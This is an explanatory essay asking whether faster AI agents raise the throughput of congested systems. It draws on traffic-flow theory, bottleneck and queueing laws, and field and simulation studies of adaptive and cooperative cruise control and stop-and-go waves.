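# Why faster individual AI agents may not raise the throughput of congested systems

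## Speed, flow and bottlenecks: the ideas needed to test the forecast

Throughput is the number of units that pass a point or leave a system in a given time, such as cars crossing a bridge in an hour or papers a journal prints in a year. It depends on how fast the people and machines in the system work and on how much they get in each other's way. Traffic engineers have studied this interference since the 1930s because, on a busy road, it matters more than how fast anyone can drive. Most of their terms apply to any system where work has to queue.

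Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with the speed of one AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and end with the output of a laboratory or a whole economy. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asks readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to picture advanced AI as a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, and writes that "for every cognitive action we can take, this country can take ten". According to Fortune (2026), he expects computing clusters to be able to run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed by about 2027. Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, considers what would follow if AI let his company, OpenAI, and others do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". RAND, an American research institute, ran a growth model in which an economy that adopts AI agents is three times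 larger by 2045 than one that keeps AI as a tool for people to use.

The inference to test is that if each actor becomes several times faster, the system yields several times more. None of these writers states it this directly, and Altman's sentence is conditional. Kerner (2016), in *Failure of classical traffic flow theories*, describes the road transport version, a general assumption that automated cars will considerably raise highway capacity. Roads make a good test case because many actors compete for the same space and detectors in the road surface count them continuously.

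### Flow, density and speed

Throughput on a road is called flow, the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour. Density is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane. Headway is the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing the same point, so a flow of 2,000 vehicles an hour means an average headway of 3,600 / 2,000 = 1.8 seconds. The capacity of a stretch of road is the highest flow it can sustain. Lapardhaja (2023), in *Impacts of Adaptive Cruise Control on Urban Congestion*, adds the condition that no queue from further down the road has reached the stretch. A bottleneck is the stretch whose capacity limits the flow of the whole road.

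One equation ties these together:

flow = density × speed

Suppose cars travel at 100 km/h and every kilometre of lane holds 20 of them. In one hour, 100 kilometres of traffic pass an observer at the roadside, with 20 cars in each kilometre, so the flow is 2,000 cars per hour. Higher speed raises flow in proportion only if density stays the same, but drivers who go faster leave more road in front of them, which lowers density.

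Engineers plot flow against density and call the curve the fundamental diagram. On a nearly empty road, each extra car adds to the flow because cars don't slow each other down, and the curve rises. It peaks at capacity. Beyond the peak, the cars are so close together that drivers slow down, the loss of speed outweighs the extra cars, and flow falls, reaching zero in a standing jam. Most flows therefore occur at two densities. A lane can carry about 1,290 vehicles an hour with 12 cars per kilometre at 108 km/h, or with 71 cars per kilometre at 18 km/h, and a roadside counter would record the same flow in both cases.

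Most researchers draw the curve of traffic flow against density as a triangle or a parabola, according to *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (Anupriya, Graham and colleagues, 2021). The measurements scatter widely on the congested side, and the falling branch, where flow drops as density rises, is less of a fixed property of the road than textbooks suggest. Anupriya and colleagues re-estimated the curve for three bottlenecks in California, correcting for weather, driver behaviour and other confounding factors. Flow kept falling with density only at the site with another merge just downstream. At the other two, flow stayed roughly level however dense the traffic became.

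### The capacity drop

Once a queue has formed behind a bottleneck, the flow leaving the bottleneck is often lower than it was just before the queue formed. This reduction is called the capacity drop. *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies measured drops of 3% to 18% at different bottlenecks. In a lane carrying 2,200 vehicles an hour, a 10% drop reduces the flow by 220 vehicles an hour at rush hour, when demand is highest.

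Han and colleagues attribute this drop in capacity to driver hesitation. They used drones to film two expressway sites in Nanjing and tracked individual cars through the queue. After braking, some drivers took longer than their normal reaction time to speed up again when the car ahead did. In one line of cars, the extra delays were about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds. Each delay leaves a gap in the traffic, and a 3.5-second gap has room for about two cars. Something similar seems to happen in tunnels and at sags, the dips where a road turns uphill. *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop* (2025) gives a typical drop of about 10% there, and notes that Japanese expressway operators have tried to recover the lost capacity by getting cars at the head of the queue to accelerate harder. Quicker drivers, human or automated, might well recover this loss.

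The size of the drop is in dispute. The economists Anderson and Davis found no drop in several hundred days of data from Californian bottlenecks. Anupriya and colleagues object that the two economists detected queues with a crude speed threshold, which can misdate when a queue forms. Their own estimates are 7.8% at the Caldecott Tunnel in Oakland, 10.9% at a site where two lanes become one, and no significant drop at a merge in Riverside. Ordinary curve fitting on the same data gave 27%, 12% and 14% respectively, so the choice of method may partly explain at least some of the larger figures in the literature. Some sites have no drop, but about 10% is a fair working number for those that do.

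Capacity is also less certain than a single figure suggests. Kerner stresses that the same flow can pass a bottleneck smoothly one day and collapse into a queue the next, and that the probability of collapse rises with the flow. Kerner rejects much of classical traffic theory on these grounds. For the arithmetic below, it is enough to treat capacity as an upper limit that real traffic approaches at some risk of collapse.

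### How much one lane can carry

A short calculation gives that limit. Picture identical cars that follow each other at a constant speed. From the front of one car to the front of the next there are three pieces of road: the length of a car, the distance that drivers leave even when they stand still, and a further distance that grows with speed because drivers keep a certain time gap. The time gap is the time between the rear of one vehicle and the front of the next; in this calculation the few metres of standstill distance go with the car's length instead. In metres:

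spacing = vehicle length + standstill distance + speed × time gap

Dividing by speed turns the spacing into a headway in seconds, and an hour has 3,600 of those. Hence:

lane capacity = 3,600 / (time gap + (vehicle length + standstill distance) / speed)

Kesting, Treiber and colleagues use a rearranged form of the same formula in *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*. They allow 7 metres per vehicle, made up of a 5-metre car and a standstill distance of 2 metres. With a time gap of 1.4 seconds and a speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the headway is 1.4 + 7/30 = 1.63 seconds and the capacity is about 2,200 vehicles an hour. This is close to the observed maximum of around 2,300 per lane cited in *Control of a lane-drop bottleneck through variable speed limits* (2013).

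Now let every car go twice as fast.

| Speed | Vehicles per hour, 1.4 s gap | Vehicles per hour, 0.6 s gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1,930 | 3,380 |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2,200 | 4,320 |
| 60 m/s (216 km/h) | 2,370 | 5,020 |
| no limit | 2,570 | 6,000 |

Doubling the speed to 60 metres per second halves each driver's travel time, but the lane carries only 8% more cars. The spacing grows from 49 metres to 91, so density falls by almost the same factor as speed rises. Even infinitely fast cars would raise the original flow by only 17%, because drivers would still keep a 1.4-second gap. Cutting that gap to 0.6 seconds at the original speed would nearly double capacity.

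The effect on throughput therefore depends on what "faster" means. Raising a car's top speed adds almost nothing to the flow of a full lane, but quicker reactions could add a lot if the car's makers and passengers use them to follow more closely. Whether they do has to be measured. The formula's central assumption, that spacing grows in a straight line with speed, does hold for one kind of partly automated car. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses a car's own sensors to keep a chosen distance to the car ahead. *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found this straight-line relationship in ACC cars on sale, over the medium to high speeds covered by its data.

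The right-hand column needs two qualifications. First, real traffic falls short of the formula. In Kesting and colleagues' simulations, the highest flow before a breakdown was always below the theoretical value, which only perfectly stable traffic reaches, and the shortfall grew as the time gap shrank. Lines of closely spaced cars tend to amplify small disturbances.

Mixed traffic is the other complication. *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handles it by putting the average time gap into the formula. If half the cars keep a gap of 1.4 seconds and half keep 0.6, the average is 1.0 and the lane carries about 2,920 vehicles an hour. Changing half the cars gives only a third of the gain from changing them all, because the long gaps take up most of the hour.

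### Stages in series, Little's law and Amdahl's law

A road is more than one lane at one point, and most work passes through several hands. Three rules cover what happens then.

When every unit must pass through several stages in sequence, the system can deliver no more than its slowest stage. Suppose a motorway narrows from three lanes to two and then widens again, and each lane can carry 2,200 vehicles an hour. The wide parts can carry 6,600 and the narrow part 4,400, so 4,400 come out at the end. Doubling the capacity of the wide parts doesn't raise this output, though drivers reach the queue sooner. Doubling the capacity of the narrow part to 8,800 raises output by half, to 6,600, when the wide parts become the bottleneck. Speeding up a stage can therefore raise the system's output by the same factor, by a smaller one, or not at all, depending on which stage it is.

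Slow cars can also hold back fast ones within a single lane. Kesting and colleagues simulated traffic in which some cars had adaptive cruise control that accelerated briskly out of a jam. The flow out of the jam rose only slowly until about half the cars had the system, because those cars were stuck behind others that accelerated more slowly, which the researchers call a "weakest link effect".

Little's law, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the number of items in a system with the time they spend there:

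items in the system = arrival rate × time spent in it

By Little's law, if 2,000 cars an hour enter a tunnel and each takes three minutes (0.05 hours) to drive through, the tunnel holds 100 cars on average. The law applies to long-run averages in a system where as much leaves as arrives, and it requires almost no other assumptions. The equation flow = density × speed is Little's law for one kilometre of road, where density is the number of cars and the inverse of speed is the time each car spends there. The law's most useful consequence is that when a bottleneck fixes the rate, doubling the number of items in the system just doubles the time each one spends there.

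Amdahl's law is about a single job. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps less than one would expect, because some of the work cannot be shared out among them. If a share p of a job's time becomes a times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by the factor

1 / ((1 − p) + p/a)

If a report takes eight hours to write and two hours to review, writing's share of the total time is p = 0.8. If writing becomes ten times faster, the job takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 hours, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if writing were instant, the review would still take two hours, so faster writing can speed up the whole job by at most a factor of five.

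Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described an example of this at a 2026 conference, reported in Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026). Human programmers rarely worry about how long a compiler, the program that turns their code into something a machine can run, takes to start, but such delays become a serious problem for much faster AI agents. In a hypothetical case, a programmer who thinks for ten minutes and then waits five seconds for the compiler spends less than 1% of the time waiting. An agent that thinks 50 times faster needs 12 seconds and then waits the same five, so it spends 29% of its time waiting and completes the cycle about 36 times faster than the programmer, not 50. That is still a large gain, and engineers can write faster compilers.

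The rule for stages in series concerns a rate, the number of jobs finished per day, while Amdahl's law concerns a delay, the time one job takes. Forecasts often switch between the two, but either can change without the other. For example, an office producing the reports just described might have ten writers and one reviewer, all working eight-hour days. The writers can finish ten reports a day, but the reviewer can check only four, so four leave the office. If writing becomes ten times faster, the work on each report falls from 10 hours to 2.8, but output stays at four a day. The writers can now finish a hundred a day. If they let a pile of 40 build up in front of the reviewer, Little's law gives an average wait of ten days, so a report reaches its reader later than before despite taking far less work. If the office had instead kept its slow writers and hired two more reviewers, output would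 have risen from four reports a day to ten, with each still taking ten hours of work.

A defender of the forecast could reasonably reply that AI agents can review as well as write, and that the millions of copies in Amodei's scenario add capacity at every stage where people let them work. If all stages become ten times faster, the series rule gives ten times the output and Amdahl's law, with p = 1, gives a tenth of the delay. This is mathematically possible, but the actual gain depends on whether some stage stays slow because it needs a physical process, a human signature or a strip of road, and on how close that stage already is to its limit. We can't determine either from a formula in advance, and both may well differ from one system to the next.

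### When haste lowers the flow

In the cases so far, a speed-up has at worst left the exit rate unchanged and lengthened the queue, but it can also reduce the exit rate. In *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (*Nature*, 2000), Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek modelled 200 people leaving a room through a door one metre wide. Each simulated person had a desired walking speed and tried to keep away from the others, and there was friction between bodies that touched. As the desired speed rose towards 1.5 metres per second, the room emptied sooner, but above that speed it emptied more slowly. People pressed together at the door, friction locked them into an arch across the opening, and they came out in bursts whenever the arch broke. Helbing and colleagues called this the "faster-is-slower effect".

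They had no suitable data from real escapes to test it on, and the effect appeared only when they set the friction high enough. Haghani and Ronchi (2023), in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*, report that some later experiments confirmed the effect and others contradicted it. In one, people told to push forward firmly but not aggressively got out at a markedly higher rate than people who left calmly. Üsten, Sieben and colleagues (2026), in *A well-motivated model of pedestrian dynamics*, conclude from a review of the experiments that haste lowers the flow only at openings narrower than about 80 centimetres and only among very highly motivated people. The door in the original simulation was wider than that. In an aircraft evacuation study they cite, passengers' eagerness sped up the evacuation through a wide exit and slowed it through a narrow one.

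## A motorway lane: predicted and measured capacity

Predictions that automated driving will double or triple motorway capacity depend on cutting the time gap between cars from about 1.4 seconds to 0.6 or less. Radar, radio and a fast computer can probably make the shorter gap possible, but whether cars keep it on a busy road also depends on which settings carmakers offer and which one drivers choose.

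### The early predictions

In one of the boldest predictions, California PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that a lane could carry two to three times as many cars if they drove in platoons of up to ten (Wang and Lim, 2022, *Reliable and Efficient Broadcast Routing Using Multipoint Relays Over VANET*). A platoon is a string of vehicles that follow each other closely under automatic control. In PATH's design, even the first car would be automated. Platoons would keep far enough apart for one to stop without hitting the one ahead, even in the worst case, but PATH accepted that cars within a platoon might bump into each other at low speed.

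The gain comes from having each platoon of ten cars share one long safety gap. At 108 km/h, a lane carrying 2,200 cars an hour has one every 49 metres, so ten of them take up 490 metres of road. Ten 5-metre cars with 4 metres between them, a spacing that PATH first tried in 1994, take up 86 metres. To triple the lane's capacity, each platoon and the gap behind it must fit into about 164 metres, which leaves 78 metres between platoons. A car needs roughly that distance to stop from this speed on a dry road, so the arithmetic is reasonable, but only for a lane without human drivers.

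In *Development and Performance Evaluation of AVCSS Deployment Sequences*, also for PATH, Shladover, VanderWerf and colleagues (2001) simulated a single lane during the transition, when automated cars and human drivers share the road. The lane had one interchange, where 200 cars an hour joined and 100 left. Human drivers kept an average gap of 1.1 seconds. Cars with ACC kept 1.4 seconds, a middle setting on the first systems to reach the market. A third group kept 0.5 seconds with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which is ACC in cars that also exchange data by radio. A CACC car receives the speed, acceleration and braking ability of the car ahead instead of inferring them from radar. A flow counted as sustainable if it lasted 90 minutes without a long queue forming.

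In the simulation, a lane of human drivers carried 2,050 vehicles an hour, a lane of ACC cars 2,200 and a lane of CACC cars 4,550. When ACC cars and human drivers shared the lane, the gain in capacity peaked at 9.5% and shrank when more than 80% of the cars had ACC. Shladover and colleagues called even this a "best case" because the simulated road had no trucks and the ACC design was very stable.

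ACC helped even though the ACC cars left longer gaps than human drivers did, which by the lane formula should have reduced the traffic they carried. In the simulation, they made up for this by smoothing out the disturbances that merging cars caused. Most ACC systems on sale have since failed to do this in tests. The result also depended heavily on the gap setting. When the team varied the gap in an all-ACC lane between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds, the effect on capacity ranged from a rise of nearly 30% to a fall of about 20%, according to *Meta-Analysis of Adaptive Cruise Control Applications* (Eilbert, Berg and Smith, 2019), a review of 67 studies for the US Department of Transportation.

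The CACC lane carried more than twice as many cars as the human one, but it was hard to get into. Drivers on the on-ramp still had to find a gap by eye. When the CACC lane was at capacity, with cars half a second apart, merging drivers waited almost four minutes on average, compared with 21 seconds beside a full lane of human drivers. Shladover and colleagues concluded that widespread CACC would need some automatic way of letting cars in.

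### Why the gain from CACC comes late

A CACC car can follow closely only if the car ahead is transmitting too. Behind any other car, it uses the longer ACC gap. Let p be the penetration rate, the share of cars that have CACC. If the cars mix at random, a given car has CACC with probability p, and so does the car in front of it, so the share of short gaps is p × p. With half the cars equipped, only a quarter of the gaps are short.

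At 108 km/h, gaps of 1.4 and 0.6 seconds give headways of 1.63 and 0.83 seconds. Hence:

average headway = 1.63 − 0.80 × p²

The table shows the resulting capacities in vehicles per hour. The last column gives capacities from PATH's simulations, in which the cars without CACC had human drivers and the short gap was 0.5 seconds.

| Cars with CACC | Short gaps | Calculated capacity | Simulated by Shladover and colleagues |
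|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2,200 | 2,050 |
| 20% | 4% | 2,250 | 2,200 |
| 40% | 16% | 2,390 | 2,500 |
| 60% | 36% | 2,680 | 2,800 |
| 80% | 64% | 3,210 | 3,400 |
| 100% | 100% | 4,320 | 4,550 |

At 50% penetration, the calculated capacity is about 2,510 vehicles an hour, 14% more than with no CACC, while full penetration adds 96%. If equipped cars could follow any car closely, the half-equipped lane would carry 2,920, as in the earlier example of mixed traffic. In both columns, about half of the gain comes from equipping the last fifth of the cars. Simulated capacity rises somewhat earlier than calculated capacity, probably because a CACC car with no equipped car ahead drives like one of PATH's well-behaved ACC cars and smooths the traffic a little.

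The first cars with CACC would rarely follow one another, so they would barely increase the lane's capacity. Kittelson, an American transport consultancy, expects a fully connected and automated fleet only after 2050, and perhaps even then only on reserved roads.

Road authorities could get some of the gain sooner by giving CACC cars their own lane. Shladover and colleagues calculated that a four-lane motorway full of human drivers carries 8,200 vehicles an hour, and that reserving one lane for CACC would raise this to 10,650. However, about 42% of all traffic would need CACC to fill the reserved lane. At 40% penetration, the same simulation gives 2,500 vehicles an hour per lane with random mixing, or 10,000 on four lanes, so most of the improvement would come without the reserved lane. With far fewer equipped cars, the reserved lane would be underused while all other traffic crowded into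 the remaining three. Consistent with this, Eilbert and colleagues cite a simulation by Liu and others in which a CACC lane helped most when 40% to 60% of cars could use it.

### The gaps that drivers choose

At 108 km/h, a half-second gap is 15 metres. People might not tolerate being driven that close to the car ahead, but PATH's simulations had assumed they would. To test this, PATH fitted radios and new control software to two Infiniti cars from Nissan, in a project for Caltrans, California's transport department. *Effect of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Traffic Flow* (Shladover, Nowakowski and colleagues, 2009) describes the cars and the plan. Members of the public would first use an ACC car as their own for about two weeks, with some days of ordinary driving for comparison. Then they would drive the CACC car with a researcher on board. The ACC offered gaps from 1.1 to 2.2 seconds,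 and the CACC from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds.

Eilbert and colleagues report that the drivers left an average gap of 1.64 seconds when driving manually, 1.53 with ACC and about 0.71 with CACC. The most common CACC choice was 0.6 seconds, the shortest available. This is good evidence for the optimists, because ordinary people accepted very nearly the gap that the predictions require.

With these averages, the lane formula gives about 1,920 vehicles an hour for human driving, 2,040 for ACC and 3,840 for CACC. Shladover, Su and Lu (2012) made a more careful estimate with a traffic simulation that used the gaps the drivers had chosen. According to Eilbert and colleagues' summary, a lane of CACC cars in the simulation carried about 4,000 vehicles an hour instead of 2,000. *Unlocking Potential Capacity Benefits of Electric Vehicles (EVs) with Adaptive Cruise Control*, by Lapardhaja, Yagantekin and colleagues,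 lists the 2012 simulation among many studies that found either harm or no significant benefit from ACC.

The test used two prototype cars with a researcher in the passenger seat, which is quite different from everyday driving. Two of Kittelson's staff tried close following in an automated vehicle at only 15 miles an hour (24 km/h) and found it unnerving. People may get used to it, or they may try the short setting briefly and then choose a longer one for their commute. Nobody can observe which they will do yet, because carmakers sell few, if any, ordinary cars with CACC.

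ACC has been on sale since 1995, and most of the evidence from normal use is discouraging. Li and colleagues describe two studies. Alkim and others put 20 Volkswagen Passats into public traffic in the Netherlands and found that speeds and headways became steadier with ACC on, but the average headway grew. Schakel and others (2017) studied drivers of four ACC models and found longer headways with ACC in saturated traffic at 60 to 100 km/h, when capacity matters. The Californian drivers, who left slightly less room with ACC than without it, look like an exception.

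Across the studies in Eilbert and colleagues' review, the average gap was 1.17 seconds for human driving and 1.44 for ACC. Many of the ACC values are settings that modellers chose for simulations, so the comparison isn't purely of observed behaviour. It does suggest that researchers who study ACC expect it to leave a slightly longer gap than human drivers do.

### Tests with real cars

Drivers choose from what carmakers offer, which varies widely. Li and colleagues pooled tests of 17 ACC models from eight manufacturers. They selected stretches of at least ten seconds when a car followed another at a steady speed and distance, and fitted a line to the spacings. They then calculated how many vehicles per hour would pass if a whole lane drove that way at 105 km/h.

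The highest result was 3,593 vehicles an hour, 75% above average human traffic, for an electric saloon from 2015 at its shortest setting. At its longest setting, the same car managed roughly 1,650, which is 20% below human traffic. Changing this one setting, which the driver probably chooses for comfort, can therefore more than halve the flow. Two other models exceeded 3,300 at their shortest settings. At the low end, a Tesla Model S at its longest setting would give a lane capacity of 1,323 vehicles an hour. The paper gives the lowest results as about 15% below the human average, but its comparisons for the electric saloon imply a human average of about 2,050, which would put the Tesla about a third below it.

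Cars on sale several years ago could already follow closely enough, in steady conditions, to produce most of the predicted gain without a radio link. This weakens the case that technology is the main obstacle. But the same cars can just as easily reduce a lane's capacity below what human drivers achieve.

Lapardhaja and colleagues tested whether an electric motor helps. An electric car delivers its full pulling force at once and slows down as soon as the driver or the computer releases the accelerator, so its ACC can follow the car ahead more closely. They drove a Hyundai Ioniq 5 behind a petrol Toyota on quiet rural roads near Dixon, California, at speeds between 56 and 96 km/h. The lead driver repeatedly slowed down and sped up to imitate joining the back of a queue and leaving the front.

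At 96 km/h and the shortest setting, the Hyundai kept a headway of 1.23 seconds, equivalent to 2,931 vehicles an hour. The medium setting gave 1.50 seconds and the long one 1.77, or about 2,400 and 2,030 vehicles an hour. In the team's earlier tests, petrol cars with ACC had averaged 1.89 seconds. After each slowdown, the Hyundai's headway returned to within 0.1 seconds of its starting value, while a petrol car had fallen 1 to 1.6 seconds further back. The difference in recovery may be more useful than the difference in steady headway, because roads lose capacity at the front of a queue.

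A Polestar 2 behaved much like the Hyundai. A Tesla Model 3 had more power for its weight than either, but it accelerated gently, fell behind after each slowdown and failed to hold a constant headway even at constant speed. Lapardhaja and colleagues attributed this to Tesla's software tuning. Again, the manufacturer's settings kept the car from following as closely as it could have.

### From two cars to a full lane

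A test with two or three cars on an empty road measures the gap that one car keeps when nobody interferes. The researchers calculated the flow for a lane in which every car keeps that gap all day, so their figures are best read as upper limits.

Real lanes fall short of the ceiling because other drivers move into the gaps and cars near exits have to leave the lane. Some cars follow at the long setting, some have no ACC, and trucks need more room than either. Disturbances can also grow as they pass down a long line of cars, and Li and colleagues warn that real flow may differ from their figures where this happens. A three-car test can show that a disturbance is starting to grow, but not how much it would grow in a line of two hundred.

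Lapardhaja, Yang and Kan fitted a car-following model to their test-road data from the Hyundai and the Polestar, then used it to simulate a 20-kilometre stretch of State Route 99 in Sacramento, with its real interchanges and short weaving sections. With every car electric and using ACC, three lanes carried 6,503 vehicles an hour, or about 2,170 per lane. This is a quarter less than the 2,931 from the two-car test. With petrol cars using ACC, the figure was 5,335, or about 1,780 per lane.

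The electric cars keep a 22% lead over the petrol ones, so that advantage seems to hold on a full road. It is unknown whether they would beat human drivers, and the team declined to make the comparison. The figure of 2,170 is close to what a good lane of human drivers carries today, but the interchanges on Route 99 would keep human drivers below it too.

Counting cars on a real motorway would be better than any of this. Lapardhaja and colleagues agree, but add that too few electric cars with ACC are on the road for a count to be meaningful. Heaslip, Goodall and colleagues (2020) also note in *Assessment of Capacity Changes Due to Automated Vehicles on Interstate Corridors* that an observer at the roadside can't tell which drivers have their ACC switched on.

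### How much of the evidence is simulation

Most of the 67 studies that Eilbert and colleagues reviewed were simulations, and a few were field tests. On motorways, ACC changed capacity by anywhere from a 26% loss to a 66% gain, with an average gain of 7%. CACC increased capacity by 3% to 100%, with an average of 59%. The averages cover just 12 results for ACC and 10 for CACC. Where a study had tried several gaps or penetration rates, the reviewers used the one with the largest effect, so 59% is an average of best scenarios, most of them probably at or near full penetration.

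The simulations are still useful for ranking the options. They agree that CACC raises capacity much more than ACC, and full penetration much more than half, and the lane formula explains why. They are less reliable on the size of the gain, which depends on inputs the modeller chooses. Most CACC simulations also leave out the loss of some radio messages, which happens in practice. Eilbert and colleagues mention a simulation by Baur and others that included it, in which the average gap grew and dangerous situations became more frequent.

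The layout of the road also matters. Kittelson, working for 14 American state transport departments, complained in 2019 that earlier studies had used single-lane "pipes" without ramps. Such a pipe resembles a reserved lane, but queues often start elsewhere. Van Arem, Van Driel and Visser had simulated a more typical bottleneck, four lanes merging into three, in *The impact of cooperative adaptive cruise control on traffic-flow characteristics*. CACC made the traffic there more stable but only slightly more efficient.

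Kittelson also objected to the spacing in some of the high predictions, which were based on cars travelling 50 feet (15 metres) apart, measured from front to front, at 70 miles an hour (113 km/h). That leaves about 9 metres of clear road between cars. The flow would be about 7,400 vehicles an hour, three times that of a very good lane today, so the tripling follows directly from the assumed spacing.

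Kittelson's own simulations included merging and weaving sections and more cautious gaps between cars. With every car connected and automated, the capacity of a lane rose from 2,400 vehicles an hour to about 3,200, a gain of 34% to 36%. The gain reached 80% on poorer stretches that carry only 1,800 today, perhaps because the lanes are narrow or there is no hard shoulder. Narrow lanes didn't affect the simulated cars, so these stretches also carried 3,200. If that holds on real roads, automation would help most at some of the places that now hold traffic up. This prediction is more interesting than the doubling of an ideal lane, but it depends just as much on a simulation.

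When Kittelson removed the radio links, capacity dropped considerably. Heaslip and colleagues found a smaller difference in Virginia. When every car on a plain stretch of motorway was equipped, ACC raised capacity by 28% and CACC raised it by 92%. But in a model of congested traffic on Interstate 95, ACC cars sometimes did worse than human drivers because their short headways led to frequent stopping and starting.

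Some of these results have already entered official planning. *Future Effective Capacity* (Grahn, Silverstein and colleagues, 2024) reports that the seventh edition of the Highway Capacity Manual, a standard American reference for estimating how much traffic roads can carry, includes capacity multipliers for traffic with connected automated cars. The multipliers come from simulations with gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds between the cars in a platoon. A planner who applies them is assuming that carmakers will sell such cars and that people will use the short gap settings.

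Grahn and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the US Department of Transportation and concluded that cars without radio links could reduce motorway capacity in many real settings over the next decade or so. They found that theoretical studies assume shorter headways and quicker reactions than tests of commercial ACC have shown. Few studies model lane changes by automated cars. In one that used recorded driving data, the automated cars took longer than human drivers to change lanes and left larger gaps in front and behind.

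Road authorities are beginning to plan for this less welcome possibility. The Minnesota Department of Transportation runs many ramp meters, the signals that control the rate at which cars enter a motorway. Its *Impacts of Automated Vehicle Feature Integration* (2025) warns that ACC can alter the spacing of vehicles and disrupt traffic flow, and describes a project to find out how the meters might need to change.

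Better technology may not shorten the gaps. A driver who is responsible for the car bears much of the risk of following too closely, but in a highly automated car more of that risk passes to the manufacturer. Grahn and colleagues expect manufacturers to respond with longer gaps, at least at first, and Kittelson gives the same reason why automated cars without radio links keep further back than people do. A computer may react in a tenth of the time a person needs, but its maker still has to decide how much of the time saved to use for carrying more cars and how much to keep as a safety margin.

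## Stop-and-go waves: cars that amplify them and cars that damp them

The lane formula describes cars that hold a steady speed, which busy traffic rarely allows. Somebody changes lanes or joins from a ramp, the driver behind brakes a little, and the next driver has to respond. If the dip in speed fades as it passes back along the line, drivers a kilometre behind never notice it. If it grows instead, they brake to a crawl, speed up and brake again. Engineers call this a stop-and-go wave, and it travels against the direction of traffic.

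Stop-and-go waves can form without an obstacle. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with 22 vehicles on a circular track 230 metres long. The track had no obstacles, but each driver amplified the small speed changes of the car ahead until a jam formed. If the way people follow each other causes such waves, cars that follow differently might remove them or make them worse.

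### String stability

A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. Suppose a driver briefly slows by 2 km/h and every follower enlarges the dip by 5%. The first follower slows by 2.1 km/h, the tenth by 3.3, the twentieth by 5.3 and the fiftieth by almost 23. For the nth follower:

dip = first dip × gainⁿ

The gain here is 1.05. With a gain of 0.95, the twentieth follower would slow by only 0.7 km/h. Passengers could hardly feel the difference between the two kinds of car, and a test with one follower would have to distinguish a slowdown of 2.1 km/h from one of 1.9 km/h. The constant percentage is a simplification. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in field experiments with human drivers, the growth levels off further down the line.

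Followers enlarge a dip mainly because they respond late. While a driver or a computer is still reacting, the gap to the car ahead shrinks, and the follower then has to drop below the leader's speed to get the gap back. The standard rule for ACC shows what can be done about this:

acceleration = K₁ × (gap − speed × time gap) + K₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The first term corrects the distance and the second matches the speed. K₁ and K₂ are numbers that the engineer chooses to set how strongly the car responds to each error. Kerner (2020), in *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow*, gives the condition for a line of such cars to be string stable:

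K₂ > (2 − K₁ × time gap²) / (2 × time gap)

When K₁ is 0.3, K₂ must be above 0.50 for a time gap of 1.4 seconds and above 1.58 for a gap of 0.6 seconds. A car following at the shorter gap must therefore respond about three times as strongly to changes in the leader's speed. So the short gaps that would double a lane's capacity are the hardest to keep stable. The rule also leaves out delay, whereas a real car needs time to process its radar signal and build up engine or brake force.

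People follow closely despite their slow reactions. Kesting and colleagues report that the most common headway in dense traffic on German and Dutch motorways is about 0.9 seconds, roughly a driver's reaction time, and that some drivers keep only 0.3 seconds. They suggest that people manage this by looking several cars ahead and anticipating traffic. The ACC rule above uses only the car directly in front, which may cancel much of the advantage of a computer's faster reactions.

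### Simulations in which a few cars remove the jam

Kesting and colleagues simulated five hours on a single lane with an on-ramp. Traffic on the main road rose from 1,200 to 1,600 vehicles an hour over two hours and then fell, while another 280 an hour joined from the ramp. The combined peak of 1,880 was more than the road could carry, and a jam formed. The researchers then replaced some of the human-driven cars with ACC cars that they had designed to avoid jams. These cars kept a time gap of 1.0 second instead of 1.5, accelerated twice as hard and braked half as hard.

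When 10% of cars were of this type, the longest delay for any driver fell by about 30% and the total delay fell by half. At 30%, no jam formed. The effect on capacity was much smaller. By the team's approximate formula, 10% of these cars add about 5% to the flow that the lane can carry before traffic breaks down.

A 5% gain in capacity can halve the delay because a queue grows by the difference between arrivals and capacity. If 1,880 vehicles arrive each hour and the road carries 1,800, the queue grows by 80 an hour. Raising capacity by 5%, to 1,890, stops that growth. On a slightly overloaded road, a small improvement in throughput can therefore greatly reduce delays, even though the road carries only slightly more vehicles.

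The result depends on the design of the simulated car. Its 1.0-second gap is shorter than most ACC users choose, and carmakers tune acceleration for comfort. Kesting and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that researchers had not settled whether ACC helps or harms traffic. The simulations that Zheng and colleagues review also give mixed results. In one, by Goni-Ros and others, the congestion at a dip in the road cleared only when more than 75% of cars had ACC. In another, by Jerath and Brennan, ACC could raise the flow or cause a jam, depending on circumstances.

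### Tests of cars on sale

Most tests of commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) have found that it amplifies speed changes. Zheng and colleagues report that Gunter and others had ACC cars follow a lead car through planned speed changes and found the systems string unstable, meaning that disturbances grow as they pass from car to car. Makridis and others, the European group behind OpenACC, a public collection of ACC test drives, came to the same conclusion. Earlier, Milanés and Shladover had driven four ACC cars in a line and found that the disturbance grew because each car responded too late. Ameli and colleagues treat the matter as settled and describe ordinary ACC as making traffic waves worse.

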